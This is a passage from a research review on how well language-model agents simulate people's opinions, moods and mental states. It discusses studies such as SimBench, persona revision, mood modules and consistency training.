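Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality questionnaires. The models predict how a group's answers to each question are distributed, and the score is essentially:

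score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction from the human answers / distance of a uniform guess from the human answers)

The distance is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of percentages. For the students' stress ratings, a uniform guess gives each of the five answers 20% and is 40 points away from the human answers. A prediction of 60% for a rating of 4, 30% for a 3 and 10% for a 5 is 15 points away and scores about 63. Predicting a 4 for everyone is 55 points away and scores −38, so always giving the most common answer can score worse than a uniform guess.

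The effect of instruction tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all the options are equally popular. On questions where people nearly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question means a split of roughly 76 to 24. On the most divisive questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

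A mediation analysis then split the average effect of tuning into a direct gain of 6.46 points, probably from better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points from more concentrated predictions. The loss could be larger for persona agents, because they usually give one answer per call, while the tuned models in this test wrote out percentages for a whole group. According to the title of a 2026 paper, instruction-tuned models "cannot sample from distributions they can describe".

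*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) studied preference training separately. It asked each simulated person twice which colour goes with each of 199 words, using small open models. A real person's two answers differ less from each other than from other people's answers. If one agent's two answers differ as much as the answers of two different agents, the simulated population amounts to one respondent with some noise.

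No model came close to the human value of 15.82 on the researchers' measure of this difference. Preference-trained models scored about 0.5 lower than versions trained only on example replies, so preference training probably explains only a small part of the shortfall. Preference training also reduced diversity in a second task, which asked, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The only base model gave too many invalid answers to be usable, so these results do not show the effect of training on example replies.

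Murthy and colleagues also found that putting unrelated or scrambled Wikipedia sentences before the question increased diversity more than demographic personas did. Some of the diversity that personas produce may therefore come from changing the prompt, regardless of what it says about the person.

Neither study measured moods, and a tendency to favor the most common answer cannot explain every error in simulated moods. The most common answer on the PHQ-8 is "not at all", so this tendency would make a population look healthier than it is, but Keough's simulated adults looked too depressed. The tendency could still be part of the explanation if the models gave the answers most typical of patients, as the average-patient hypothesis proposes.

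Larger models did better on SimBench, but letting models reason before answering hardly changed their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 45 models tested, scored 40.8 without reasoning and 39.5 with it, though stronger models have appeared since.

### Does training make simulated people too calm?

Several research groups, including Park's and Petrov's, suspect that training for helpfulness and safety makes simulated people too agreeable, too calm or too quick to recover. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients who are "instantly cured", going from clinically depressed to thriving within a few turns. The researchers attribute this to preference training, which they say often gives models overly cheerful personas.

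The behaviour is well documented, but none of these studies gave the same persona to a model before and after training to test whether training causes it. Other possible causes include the simulated therapist's leading questions in *PSI-Bench* and the fact that only the text carries a bad mood from one turn to the next.

SimBench offers indirect evidence about the effects of alignment training. Even the best models did very badly, often worse than a uniform guess, on questionnaires about Machiavellianism (a manipulative, cynical attitude to others) and conspiracy beliefs. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training prevents models from simulating views that conflict with it. However, their breakdown by dataset covers only tuned models, so it cannot show whether base models did better. The same models also did badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, where safety training is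 a less obvious explanation.

Models with this kind of training can also produce simulated people who are too unwell. Keough's adults were too depressed, and the simulated eating disorder patients were too ill. Researchers could test the effect of this training by having a base model and its tuned version play the same patients with the same therapist, then comparing how long each patient's low mood lasts. Such tests are rare, perhaps partly because base models are harder to keep in a conversation.

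The problem may also come from the limits of what models can learn from text. Zhang and Ma collected word associations from three models and from people, then used each set to predict how pleasant or arousing people find various words. The human associations predicted these ratings better. One possible reason is that all three models learned mainly from text, while people also learn what "afraid" means from feeling fear. The study did not test whether this causes the difference.

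### When changing one fact changes the whole person

Suppose a researcher wants to know how losing a job affects stress. They write a persona of a 45-year-old employed man, change "employed" to "unemployed", and find that his simulated stress rises from 40 to 60 out of 100. Some of that rise may come from other differences between employed and unemployed people. Unemployed people in the model's training data more often had poor health, low earnings or earlier depression, so the model may simulate the man as having these problems too. If they account for 12 of the 20 points, the effect of losing the job is only 8 points.

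In a real experiment, random assignment prevents this because the participants' health and history are already fixed. A simulated person has no history beyond the persona, so the model fills in the rest. The researcher has to distinguish a fall in income after the job loss, which is part of its effect, from low earnings in the years before, which are not. Zhang and Ma similarly point out that telling a model that someone is 65 may also imply retirement, worse health and a different income.

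In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal price and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the current price was higher, the model assumed that the customer had paid more last time and that competing products cost more too, so a high price no longer looked like a bad deal. In a survey of 991 Americans, people bought less as prices rose, while the simulated customers' purchases rose at first and then fell.

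The researchers distinguish two questions that the same prompt can express:

- P(purchase | price): how often do people buy when the price happens to be this high?
- P(purchase | do(price)): how often would they buy if someone set the price this high and changed nothing else?

Experimenters want to know how an event such as job loss would affect the same person, but models learn mostly from data on differences between people, such as those who happen to be unemployed and those who have jobs.

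Adding missing facts to a persona can make its behavior more realistic, but it can also introduce new errors. Demographic details made the simulated demand more realistic. When Gui and Toubia also specified the price of a competing drink, however, the agents bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than that drink and never otherwise, whereas real shoppers often don't check the other price. In another test, they increased the number of facts about each customer from 14 to 30, including the Big Five personality traits. The error fell at first and then rose, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to whatever the persona mentioned. Similarly, if a persona describes a man's savings in detail, the simulated man might think about little else after losing his job.

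Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random. The table shows the average error in the predicted probability of buying. The fine-tuned models learned from survey answers about other types of product.

| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that describes the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned with ordinary prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
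| Fine-tuned with prompts that describe the experiment | 0.130 | 0.113 |

Describing the experiment in the prompt made every tested model's predictions of average purchase rates at each price more accurate, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also told the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's behaviour instead of as the customer, and this change of role may explain part of the gain. The study did not measure mood.

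To study job loss, a researcher could give both versions of the man the same detailed history and have one lose his job through an event unrelated to his health, such as his factory closing and dismissing everyone. The Smallville experiment with bad news similarly added the news to characters who already had memories. The researcher could then apply Gui and Toubia's check by asking the model about the man's health and earnings before the closure. If the answers differ between the two versions, the comparison is still confounded.

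### Choosing the facts in a persona

Since more facts are not always better, researchers need a way to choose them. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, September 2026) compared six ways of picking five facts about each respondent, using four surveys from the United States and Germany and six open models. For each survey, the models predicted answers to the ten questions on which people agreed most and the ten on which they disagreed most.

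Adding personas brought the simulated distributions closer to the human ones on questions where people disagreed, but moved them further away on questions where people agreed. This fits the SimBench results, since a tuned model that tends towards one answer needs information about the person before it will give another. But random facts might also have spread out the answers, as the scrambled sentences did in Murthy's study, and Fröhling and colleagues did not include random personas as a control.

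The choice of facts made more difference on the divisive questions, which suggests that content matters too. Picking the facts that correlated most strongly with the answer in the survey data worked better than asking the language model which facts would be useful, and the models' choices often changed from one run to the next. For a simulation of stress, facts about sleep and worry might therefore be more useful than age and occupation. However, finding the correlations requires human answers to the same question or a similar one.

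Fröhling and colleagues compared only the totals for each answer, so the improvement was in distributional fidelity. They did not test individual fidelity or follow anyone's changing states. The questions covered attitudes, behaviour and circumstances.

### Revising a persona after seeing the person's words

A researcher can also correct a persona by comparing the agent with the real person, and *DPRF* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automated this process. An agent with a generic persona first writes a text, such as a social media post in the role of someone with moderate depression. In a second prompt, an LLM compares this text with the real person's and lists differences in, for example, beliefs and emotions. In a third, an LLM rewrites the persona to reduce those differences. The cycle repeats up to 20 times.

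The table shows results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful of the five models, when it compared the texts without a fixed list of categories. The score measures similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Text to reproduce | Generic persona | Revised persona |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about depression | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Posts rated for suicide risk | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Answers in public interviews | 0.43 | 0.48 |

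These gains are hard to interpret because the method appears to score the revised persona on the same post it used for the revision. If the real post is about a break-up, the comparison can reveal this, and the next version of the persona will probably mention it. The overlap in wording with the depression posts also rose, from 0.11 to 0.38, so the revisions may have copied some of the original phrases into the persona.

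The interview results fit this explanation, since the agent already knew the topic from the preceding conversation and revising the persona helped much less. Yao and colleagues instead attribute the small gain to the complexity of interviews, where answers depend on the setting and the speaker's aims.

The texts came from real people, some in distress, which makes this study more relevant to psychological states than most work on personas. But it measured how similar the texts were, and no one asked the writers how they felt. A useful test would be to revise a persona with someone's posts from one week, then use it to predict their posts and mood ratings in the next.

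### Giving an agent a mood

The characters in Smallville had no separate variable for mood. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, added one in a program called PSYA, which runs on Llama 3 70B. PSYA represents feelings on three timescales. Emotions are brief reactions to events, moods can last for days or weeks, and personality stays the same.

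The program describes each emotion by its pleasure, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), each from −1 to 1. Sadness has a pleasure value of −0.6 and happiness 0.4. To update the mood, the program averages the current emotions, weighted by their strength, and moves the mood part of the way towards the result. Suppose Mara fails an exam and feels sadness at a strength of 0.8 and happiness at 0.2:

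average pleasure = (0.8 × −0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.2) = −0.40

If her mood starts at 0 and moves a quarter of the way, its pleasure value becomes −0.10. Another bad event would lower that value further, and without new events the mood would fade. A bad evening can therefore affect her the next morning even if the program does not retrieve the memory of it.

Three evaluators rated agents in scenes such as a job interview and a confession. Adding the emotion module raised the score for natural emotions from 3.65 to 4.36 out of 5. After a failed confession, agents without the module soon felt positive again, while those with it stayed upset longer. Both used the same underlying model, which supports the idea that fast recovery is partly a problem of agent design. The result does not show that the slower recovery matches that of humans, because the rate at which moods fade was not based on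 human data.

Dong's team also simulated an experiment on learned helplessness, in which people who have had no control over an unpleasant noise later fail to stop one they could stop. Their program has other optional modules, including ones for self-reflection and imagining future events.

| | Failures in the group that became helpless | Failures in the two comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 13% and 11% |
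| Agents without the new modules | 5% | 8% and 5% |
| With the emotion module | 55% | 7% and 4% |
| With the self-reflection module | 61% | 5% and 7% |
| With the module for imagining events | 11% | 4% and 14% |
| With all modules | 53% | 11% and 7% |

(The paper labels the first group as the one that could stop the earlier noise, but the theory predicts helplessness in the group that could not, so the labels are probably reversed.)

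The complete program came close to the human results. Dong and colleagues credit the emotion module, but agents with the self-reflection module and apparently no emotion module also became helpless, so carrying a mood forward is not the only way to produce helplessness. In a separate experiment on cognitive dissonance, the team reproduced the human result only after changing the prompts and giving the agents a system of values. That match is weaker evidence because a set-up chosen to fit one set of results may fail on another, as happened in Cummins's first study.

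PSYA made agents more plausible and matched group results in classic experiments more closely. Testing whether it reproduces psychological states would require repeated reports from real people, to check whether the agents' moods last about as long as people's.

### Rewarding agents for staying in character

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to stop the sudden cures by training the model further. A language model judge checks each of the agent's lines against its persona, and reinforcement learning rewards the agent for lines that fit, which makes such lines more likely. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B this way to play a patient, a student and a partner in casual conversation.

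Compared with the original model, the share of consistent lines rose by 37.6% for patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% for conversation partners, and it stayed high in longer conversations. The judge agreed with human raters on 88% of the patient lines they checked, so the gains are probably not just due to the judge's biases. But the human raters agreed with each other only 75% of the time, which suggests that judging consistency in a conversation about mental health is partly subjective.

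Consistency with a persona is also different from fidelity to a real person. GPT-4o mini wrote the 100 patient descriptions, and no real patients took part. If a description exaggerates depression, the training rewards the agent for exaggerating it in every line. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. For example, the judge could rate a simulated patient as inconsistent for feeling slightly better after a good conversation, as a real patient might.

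Researchers could instead train agents to change realistically by rewarding them for improving or relapsing at the same pace as patients in real conversations. A judge would have to compare whole conversations, since a single line can't show whether the pace is right.

### Making simulated populations more varied

A simulated population can also be too uniform because the same few kinds of persona keep appearing. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by automating the search for programs that write varied personas. Each program places 25 people along two or three dimensions, such as budget and taste in food, and then expands each position into a full description. The agents complete a questionnaire, and a language model repeatedly edits the programs that produce the most varied answers. After 500 rounds, the best programs beat all the alternatives on six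 measures of diversity, using ten questionnaires not used in the search.

The aim was coverage, or including rare kinds of people as well as common ones. Coverage is useful for testing a therapy chatbot, because the users it is most likely to fail may be unusual, but it can mislead researchers who are estimating prevalence. If simulated adults were spread evenly over the PHQ-8's 25 possible totals, a fifth of them would score 20 or more, compared with 0.6% of US adults. Paglieri and colleagues point out that researchers can resample a varied population to match any target but need human data to know the target.

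They also report that their personas matched real distributions of human traits better than personas designed to reflect population statistics. This comparison did not test whether individual agents matched real people or changed realistically over time. Personas that cover the full range of each trait may also combine traits unrealistically, whereas the real symptom profiles used for simulated patients contain realistic combinations of symptoms.

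### Training on human choices

Developers could avoid some of the effects of assistant training by fine-tuning a base model on what people did in experiments. Binz and colleagues built Centaur this way, training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a large collection of laboratory experiments. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur on SimBench, whose surveys and questionnaires differ much from laboratory tasks.

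Centaur scored 8.5, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 16.6. Both did better than the base model. The instruction-tuned model gained most on questions where people agree, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to represent disagreement. Hu and colleagues suggest that better simulators will need to combine these strengths.

This result is a reason not to treat a model trained on human choices as a general substitute for people. Centaur was trained on far more human behaviour than an ordinary assistant, but its advantage on divisive questions did not make up for its weakness elsewhere. Fine-tuned digital twins had similar difficulty with questions that were new to them. SimBench scores only the distribution of a group's answers, so Centaur's result there does not show whether it could predict how one person's mood will change after a bad night or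 a failed exam. Training a model to do that would require data in which the same people report their states repeatedly, along with what happened to them in between.
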